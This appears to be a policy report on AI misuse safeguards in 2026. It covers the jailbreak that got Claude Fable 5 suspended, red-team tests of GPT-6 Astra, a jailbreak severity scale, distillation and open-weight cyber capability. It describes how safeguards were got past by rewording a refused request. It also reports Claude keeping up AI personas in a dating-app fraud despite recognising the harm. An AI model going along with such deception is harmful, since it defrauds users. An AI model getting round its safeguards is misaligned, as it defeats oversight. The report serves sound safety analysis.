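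The tests of Astra with its safeguards on are better evidence of what the public can get from it. OpenAI first tried known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. It then searched for new methods and found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added and continued to test protections against these, but did not say how many jailbreaks it had found or how much help Astra gave.

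One measured part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on an Nvidia A100 chip, or nearly 23 years on a single chip. That figure covers only the model under test, not the attackers. OpenAI's red team could also read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot do. Ordinary attackers would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks, but OpenAI's search did find gaps in Astra's safeguards before the launch.

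Four private firms also tested the safeguards. OpenAI gave them a special API that showed which stage had blocked a request, so they could look for weak points more systematically than a normal customer. In this respect, their conditions were much better than those in Anthropic's bounties. OpenAI did not name the firms or report how many hours they spent, which makes it harder to judge how much their failure means.

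None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI first checks how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then uses ExploitBench to check how much of its ability the model keeps. The second check matters because a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it degrades the model so much that it can't write an exploit. But a firm could get a few harmful answers, as AISI did from Fable 5, without meeting these criteria.

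OpenAI's published results include no government institute's test of Astra's misuse safeguards. AISI published an evaluation of Astra in September, but it tested in simulations whether the model would attack software suppliers without permission, not whether a malicious user could get past its safeguards.

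## How serious was the bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Judging by the public evidence, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 gave its discoverers little or nothing they could not have got from weaker public models. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't show whether the same technique would have worked on harder tasks, where the underlying model is far ahead of the weaker models.

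### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and was one of the first Project Glasswing partners. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

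Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the export-control directive that the company received at 5:21 p.m. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

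Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its release. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*).

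Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations that, according to Poireault, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. This order is odd if the bypass was the only concern, because Mythos 5 already has the cyber safeguards lifted, so its users gained nothing from a way around Fable 5's. The government seems to have also cared about who could use a model this capable.

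### What the Amazon researchers got

According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and gave a fuller account in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, as well as new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request but complied with a differently worded one. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing whether a fix had worked.

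The bypass took little effort, and Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found it easy. Neither she nor Anthropic mentions any previously unknown flaw in real software, the kind of discovery that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

Anthropic's "demonstration" and Moussouris's test scripts may be the same thing. To check a fix, a programmer often runs the input that used to trigger the flaw and confirms that it no longer does. An attacker can use the same input to trigger the flaw on an unpatched machine, although it usually falls well short of a working attack.

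Anthropic then gave the same material to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in the report. All eight models that Anthropic listed could reproduce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5. The result for Opus 4.8 matters most because that model would have answered the researchers' request if the safeguards had caught it. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, but Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models found the flaws without any bypass.

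The retest has weaknesses. Anthropic ran it while its main product was off the market, and did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance each one got. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw once in 20 tries is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

A larger doubt is that the code used to test the technique had known or planted flaws. Such tests show that the technique could get Fable 5 to look for flaws, but not how good a flaw it could have found, because a model may have read about a known flaw in training and people tend to plant fairly simple ones. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5 took over some open-source programs and Opus 4.8 took over none. If the technique had worked on code like that, it might have given the public an ability that no other available model offered. Anthropic says the technique exposed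 no abilities unique to the Mythos level, but reported no attempt to use it on harder targets. Fable 5's other defences might have stopped such an attempt.

### The case for the suspension

The government has published little of its reasoning. Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Most of the rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. One official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first so that the government could harden its own security. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, which had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. White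 House adviser David Sacks, quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, hoped Anthropic would fix the issue and Fable would return to general release.

These remarks support a reasonable argument for a pause, even if the flaws in the report weren't serious. On that Thursday evening, nobody knew how many of the safeguards the technique could bypass. If it could bypass them all, anyone with a Claude account had something close to Mythos 5, and attackers could have done lasting damage before Anthropic finished its tests. A short pause, even one that proved unnecessary, might then have done less harm than waiting for the results.

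But this argument supports a pause of only days, with the evidence disclosed, and the suspension lasted more than two weeks. Anthropic had also notified officials several times about the planned release, and they had not objected, a source close to the company told Axios.

### The case against it

Anthropic replied that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It had said at launch that some jailbreaks would get through, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

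Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she called the behaviour "the model working as intended" and said that Anthropic was not paying her. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. She argues that defenders need a model to repair code, explain why the repair matters and write a test for it, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

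She is probably right about the value of the work, but her claim that it was "not a bypass" is harder to defend. Fable 5 refused the first request and did much the same job when the researchers asked differently, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if a harmless one. Anthropic took a position between hers and the government's, treating the technique as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin. The single demonstration fits this description less well than the rest. In the list of blocked uses it published in July, Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, so the right category depends on how close the code came to a working exploit.

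Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Luta Security, the colleagues who signed with Moussouris had not read the Amazon report. The letter is therefore poor evidence about the bypass, though it is good evidence of how the suspension hurt defenders. Stokel-Walker cites Mozilla as an example of defensive work with these models. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox.

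Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and the company gave no test results. Safeguards can also be strong overall and still have a gap. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls. He said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say in that remark how serious he thought the bypass had been.

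### The fix and the 99% figure

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, a single filter aimed at one technique ended the standoff. The filter is a new classifier that Anthropic trained, in consultation with the government, to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

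Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws in Anthropic's retest. The bypass therefore provided almost no uplift for the tasks in the report, and the fix removed almost none. The fix is useful mainly if the technique could also have unlocked harder work.

The 99% figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. Anthropic built the classifier to catch this behaviour and tested it on the same behaviour. It did not publish the number of attempts or say how far the testers varied their wording. Suppose a classifier blocks one technique 99% of the time and another 60%. A test that used both equally would average 79.5%, but an attacker who knew both would use the second and get through on 40% of attempts. Safety depends on the blocking rate for the best technique an attacker can find, and nobody can measure that rate for techniques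 that testers haven't discovered.

Tests in which people look for their own way past the safeguards are better evidence. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published four weeks after Fable 5's return, reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but that FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Fable 5 is therefore unlikely to have had the kind of cheap, general weakness the government may have feared, though a better-funded attacker might still find one.

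The fix also caused more false positives in routine coding, which partly confirmed Moussouris's prediction that any repair would weaken the model for defenders.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had argued about how serious the bypass was without an agreed way to measure severity. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

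Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, the same four that Anthropic later used for Fable 5.1, and add up the scores.

- **Capability gain**, the help beyond existing tools, gets the top score of 4 for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
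- **Breadth** is zero for a technique that works on only one flaw.
- **Ease of weaponization** covers only the work that remains once the attacker knows the technique.
- **Discoverability** gets full marks for a public technique, and zero for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential.

Capability gain, the first axis, is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization, the third, is about expertise in handling AI models. A jailbreak that produced expert-level exploits but needed a very skilled prompter would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

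The total gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if someone has already used the jailbreak to find a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if no quick repair is possible. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and an example of a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

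If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs use. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. The same output today would give zero capability gain, because the baseline now includes security scanners, all of which detect Log4Shell.

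Measuring capability gain against what attackers can already get follows from the definition of uplift, and it stops people from treating widely available information as a new danger. But if several companies release models as capable as Mythos 5 and attackers can get dangerous help from all of them, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what the others already provide. Each jailbreak would score low on capability gain even though attackers as a group had become much more dangerous. The scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to repair first, but it is less suited to a government that wants to know how much danger all the models create together.

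### Scoring the June bypass

The public facts allow a rough attempt at scoring the Amazon technique.

| Axis | Public facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker public models produced the same results in Anthropic's retest | Zero, if the technique could reach nothing harder |
| Breadth | The technique revealed several flaws, with one demonstration | Above zero |
| Ease of weaponization | The requests were simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps and did not build a full attack | Somewhere in the middle |
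| Discoverability | Amazon reported it two days after the release, and the press described it within a week | High at first, then full marks |

With a capability gain of zero, the bypass is CJS-0. The other three axes would all have raised the score, since the bypass was easy to learn, fairly easy to use and good for more than one flaw. Even a modest capability gain would therefore have made it a worrying jailbreak. The rating depends on capability gain, the one axis where the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, and where a test on harder code would have been most informative.

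### Since July

Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained from Fable 5 in June would probably be permitted under the looser policy that Anthropic adopted for Fable 5.1 in September. By then the public could also use Opus 5 to search for such flaws, so the baseline for measuring uplift had risen here too.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, had since proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks. The system, which is still a proposal, is modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which is close to Anthropic's list.

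A common severity scale would not settle who does the scoring. Adam Gleave, the chief of FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers before release, but still finds that they dispute the severity of what he reports and decide alone when to fix it. He and his co-authors add in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers do not guarantee to act on any particular finding. Researchers can now submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, but Anthropic reviews the submissions itself. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic with a direct line to the White House, could force the issue in a way that most researchers cannot.

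## What uplift remains when no safeguard is bypassed?

A malicious user who never tries a jailbreak can still get some help from Claude Fable 5. When the classifiers block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Fable 5 answers permitted security questions, requests outside the classifiers' scope and anything that looks like ordinary work. For building exploits, this help adds little to what attackers can get from models that anyone can download. It could add more in long software projects, where the user gets the full model, but the attackers that Anthropic has described so far used Anthropic's less capable models.

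### Fallback answers and permitted security work

Since anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly, fallback answers matter only if that model offers attackers more than they can get without Anthropic.

For exploits, fallback answers from Opus 4.8 seem to offer hardly anything more than Kimi K3 does. CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AISI in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. In Anthropic's own run of the test, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 flags out of 16, or 35%. The testers may have used different settings, but both models almost never finished an exploit. Opus 4.8 did so in two of 410 runs, and Kimi K3 did so on none of the 41 flaws. Opus 4.8 also has some cyber safeguards of its own, while Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting the work. An attacker who wants an exploit therefore has little reason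 to settle for fallback answers.

Anthropic also lets Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models can find, and tests of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) support that decision. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that in tests by two security companies, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Open-weight models seem to be closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

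Anthropic also gives a weaker argument for allowing these searches. Security experts and the US government, it says, have long favoured finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly, since defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. This supports disclosure, but an attacker who finds a flaw with Fable 5 will keep it secret. Anthropic accepts that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a security patch, so it blocks Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically. That block does little to hinder someone who can already write exploits, so the permitted searches probably help skilled attackers more than novices.

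Anthropic also intends the classifiers to allow routine security and IT work, including debugging, running cloud systems and reverse-engineering malware. An intruder in an unfamiliar network needs some of the same knowledge as the network's administrator.

### Fraud and propaganda

Fable 5's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud unless it involves malware or other hacking. AISI has developed a way to measure how much AI models help in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, but a real case illustrates the problem better.

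Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, though about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April, Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 of these personas, in conversations with at least 25,000 people. These people had to pay to keep talking once they had used up a quota.

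Claude mainly helped the studio operate at a larger scale. The studio could already build apps and recruit real people for video calls, and it used other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single conversation. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including a few in which it had recognised the harm in its reasoning. Anthropic banned the accounts, most of which belonged to networks that resell access to its models. It says it often disrupts such accounts by looking for signs of account abuse, which do not depend on what users write.

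A better classifier would not have helped much, since the evidence lay outside the conversations. Fable 5 would probably have given the studio little uplift, though, because models that cost much less than its launch price of $50 per million output tokens can also write a convincing dating message. This kind of fraud can do great harm even when using Fable 5 adds little to it.

The same is largely true of propaganda. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. Where no classifier blocks a request, the model's own refusals are the main limit, and they can be uneven. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic got Claude to write news scripts and employment contracts that demanded political loyalty. Claude refused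 to name real people as militants when the aim was to provoke action against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

### Ordinary-looking work

Fable 5 helps an attacker most with work that does not look like an attack. Anthropic says the model's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change across a 50-million-line codebase, work that would have taken a team more than two months. Any user gets that full ability in sessions without fallback.

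Large criminal operations need a lot of ordinary work, such as planning, managing servers, translating documents and organising data. AI safety researchers have shown that parts that each look harmless can add up to a harmful whole.

Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8 does not extend to ordinary software work, because a request for a database should not trigger the classifiers. Fable 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at building software, so it probably does give some uplift here. How much depends on whether software work limits the attacker. The uplift may be large for one person working alone and very small for an intelligence agency with its own programmers.

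### Does help that is available elsewhere count as uplift?

Developers are right that blocking a question on Fable 5 protects nobody and gets in defenders' way if a free model answers it just as well. But two models that can both do a job may differ greatly in how reliably they do it. By July, Kimi K3 and four public closed-weight models had all completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. At those rates, an attacker would need ten runs on average with Kimi K3 and fewer than two with either of those two closed models. A rule based only on whether some other model can do the job would treat all three as equal.

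Open-weight models are less reliable, but being cheaper partly makes up for this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that a full-length run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes complete a run, and V4-Pro fell well short of the leading models on The Last Ones.

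In the September report, Anthropic's threat investigators use a broader idea of uplift, which is how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. None of the hacking operations in that report depended on an entirely new kind of technique, but with AI one person could do work that used to take a team. By this standard, a model can give a lot of uplift without providing any new information. Anthropic uses a narrower standard to decide which flaws Fable 5 may look for, counting only help that attackers could not get elsewhere. The same task can therefore count as safe under that standard and as uplift under the broader one.

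### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability in a July comparison with Kimi K3. The US models' average ExploitBench score comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
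| V8 flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind, most clearly at finishing exploits. But it was well ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. GLM-5.2 had scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the simulated attack.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models released four months earlier on its short cyber tasks. On the simulated networks, which require a model to keep to a plan for much longer, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind closed models on an index by the research group Epoch AI. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate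 open-weight models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

In July AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would also make the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October and followed by its weights in November, soon made that jump on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones.

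*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These numbers are too small to show that Kimi is better, but they make a large gap in Mythos 5's favour unlikely. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

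Five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners only, attackers could therefore download a model roughly as good at attacking networks. For such attacks, even completely bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would now give them little that Kimi K3.1 Pro does not. This may not be true of exploits for browsers and other hardened software, where Mythos 5 was strongest and Kimi K3 failed completely in July.

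The restricted models have also improved. Mythos 5.2 is stronger than Mythos 5, and Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult simulated network. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could beat it. Safeguards on the newest models therefore still withhold some capability from attackers, but perhaps only for months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Martin cites, thinks open-weight models are likely to match today's closed frontier in 2027.

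### Distillation

A public version can also help attackers who never use it, if another developer distils it by training a model on its answers and as much of its reasoning as possible. The copy gains some of the ability without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that the danger grows if the developer then publishes the weights, because no government can control where the ability spreads.

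Blocking cyber requests does not fully prevent distillation from transferring hacking ability. In its own research, Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the recorded exchanges contain little about cybersecurity. General reasoning improves performance on nearly every task, including hacking, so a copy can gain some of the original model's hacking ability from harmless coding exercises.

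In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude 16 million requests for this purpose, as CyberScoop (2026) reported. In its September report, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies in the same week, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026).

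Fable 5's safeguards seem to have held up well against one of these companies. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) tried to extract Fable's cyber skills. According to Anthropic, the safeguards degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Opus 4.6 has no classifiers that block cyber requests. This is useful evidence because Zhipu had a strong motive and was not a hired tester.

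Zhipu gave up on Fable, but its GLM-5.3 still went on to lead the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Nobody has established how much of that performance came from distillation. Axios reported that one of the security companies that tested GLM-5.2 suspected it was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment.

### Three hacking operations

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had AI carry out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026, Anthropic had found this use of AI among every class of attacker it investigated. All the hacking operations in its September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, though Anthropic does not say which model did what.

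The most capable attackers were a Russian-speaking espionage group whose methods match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Such groups already build their own spying tools and phishing sites. Claude took over much of the routine work, from setting up servers to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents reworked it until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools, and the automation removed much of that delay. Fable 5's classifiers should block the malware work but are less likely to block the data sorting.

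A second group, made up of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, searched for software flaws around the clock and targeted about 50 organisations. In one month, a single automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment. The operators had some training. The two students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Claude did many more hours of skilled work than they could have done themselves, and it kept working while they were away. Most of this research was on compiled software, which Fable 5.1's rules keep away from the full model. Still, the case shows that less capable models could already do a lot for people with some training.

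The third attacker was a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and ran the campaign for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Claude helped write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four websites. It also helped build a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement. A search engine is ordinary software, and Fable 5 would probably build a better one. Anthropic thinks AI made this activist as capable as a professional group, but it does not say how skilled the activist was beforehand, so the uplift is hard to judge.

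Anthropic says it disrupted all three operations, which had already stolen data, and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It does not explain how it first detected the attackers.

Many of the attackers in the report went to some trouble to use Claude, through stolen keys, resellers and fake accounts, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model. This suggests that Claude gave them something the open-weight models did not. It is not conclusive, because with a stolen key the victim also pays for the computing and the activity appears under the victim's name.

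### The lack of known attacks with Fable 5

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on any Fable or Mythos model in the period its report covered. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of that period: three days in June, then July and August. And an attacker whose blocked requests went from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might appear in the records as an Opus user. The report covers only Claude, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the report is not evidence either way about Astra.

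The strength of this finding depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice misuse. If five attackers had misused Fable 5 and Anthropic had an independent 20% chance of catching each one, it would have missed all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With a 60% chance of catching each one, it would have missed all five about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The real detection rate is unknown, but it is probably lowest for people whose requests look like ordinary work. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against large, open hacking campaigns with Fable 5 than against quiet use of it to support an attack.

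It is also consistent with attackers choosing less protected models, as Zhipu did. Some criminals want more capable models. A Russian-speaking group that had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology platforms attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The group said it wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed.

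## How does the answer differ for biology and chemistry?

Claude Fable 5 launched with a much broader block on biology and chemistry than on cybersecurity, although Anthropic was less certain how dangerous the underlying model was in those two fields. Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude Mythos 5 could speed up expert teams working on new weapons, but testers can't check whether the resulting plans would work. In the largest laboratory trial to date, AI gave novices little measurable help, but the trial used models about a year older than Fable 5.

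### From a narrow block to a broad one

Anthropic's earlier models also had safeguards for biology and chemistry, but these covered only a narrow set of weapons-related tasks. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it no longer relied on such a narrow block because it was concerned that well-funded malicious actors would seek help with very risky biological research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

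A narrow block is hard to enforce in biology because dangerous work can look just like medical research. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic gave both examples in August, when it retrained the biology classifier to cause fewer false positives. Since then, Fable 5 has answered many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still doesn't answer requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it isn't usable for professional drug development.

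The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes researchers who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. In May, one asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. A classifier designed to detect weapons requests would be unlikely to block a grant application. Anthropic banned the accounts but was unsure what the researchers wanted to achieve, so the cases are better evidence of concealment than of weapons programmes.

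### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With its help, a well-funded team could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

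Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds it hard to say with full confidence that the model passes the threshold. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but places it near the border and calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. It considers the catastrophic risk from novel weapons low, though higher than for any previous model, and its estimate carries significant uncertainty.

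A model can fall short of the CB-2 threshold and still provide a lot of uplift, because CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, not helping them. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially increase its chances of success. A state weapons programme that already employs the specialists could therefore gain a great deal from a model below the threshold.

### The evidence behind the judgement

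Much of the evidence comes from experts who worked with an early version of Mythos 5 with its harmlessness safeguards removed. They found that it made research faster and broader, and two biologists rated it at least as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. But it was weak at original ideas and tended to present optimistic plans that it withdrew when challenged. It also made errors that could ruin a project if nobody caught them, so it is more useful to people who already know the field.

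Anthropic also ran exercises in which people planned attacks on paper. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all their plans had critical gaps. In a chemistry exercise, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

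The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggests Mythos 5 made up for the missing expertise. But when Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. With so few teams, one unusually good or bad team can change the result. Because every team had the model, neither exercise directly measured how much it improved their work.

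In an automated test of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.221. At launch, blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which scored 0.47. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore removed only a small part of Mythos 5's advantage over experts in this kind of knowledge. Most of the protection had to come from the narrower classifiers for weapons requests, which Anthropic also uses on its Opus models.

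Anthropic publicly explained the broad block using another automated test. Models had to predict which altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still assemble correctly. The virus causes no disease, and researchers use it to carry gene therapies into cells. But the ability to make these predictions could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Mythos 5 beat a specialised protein model by reasoning alone.

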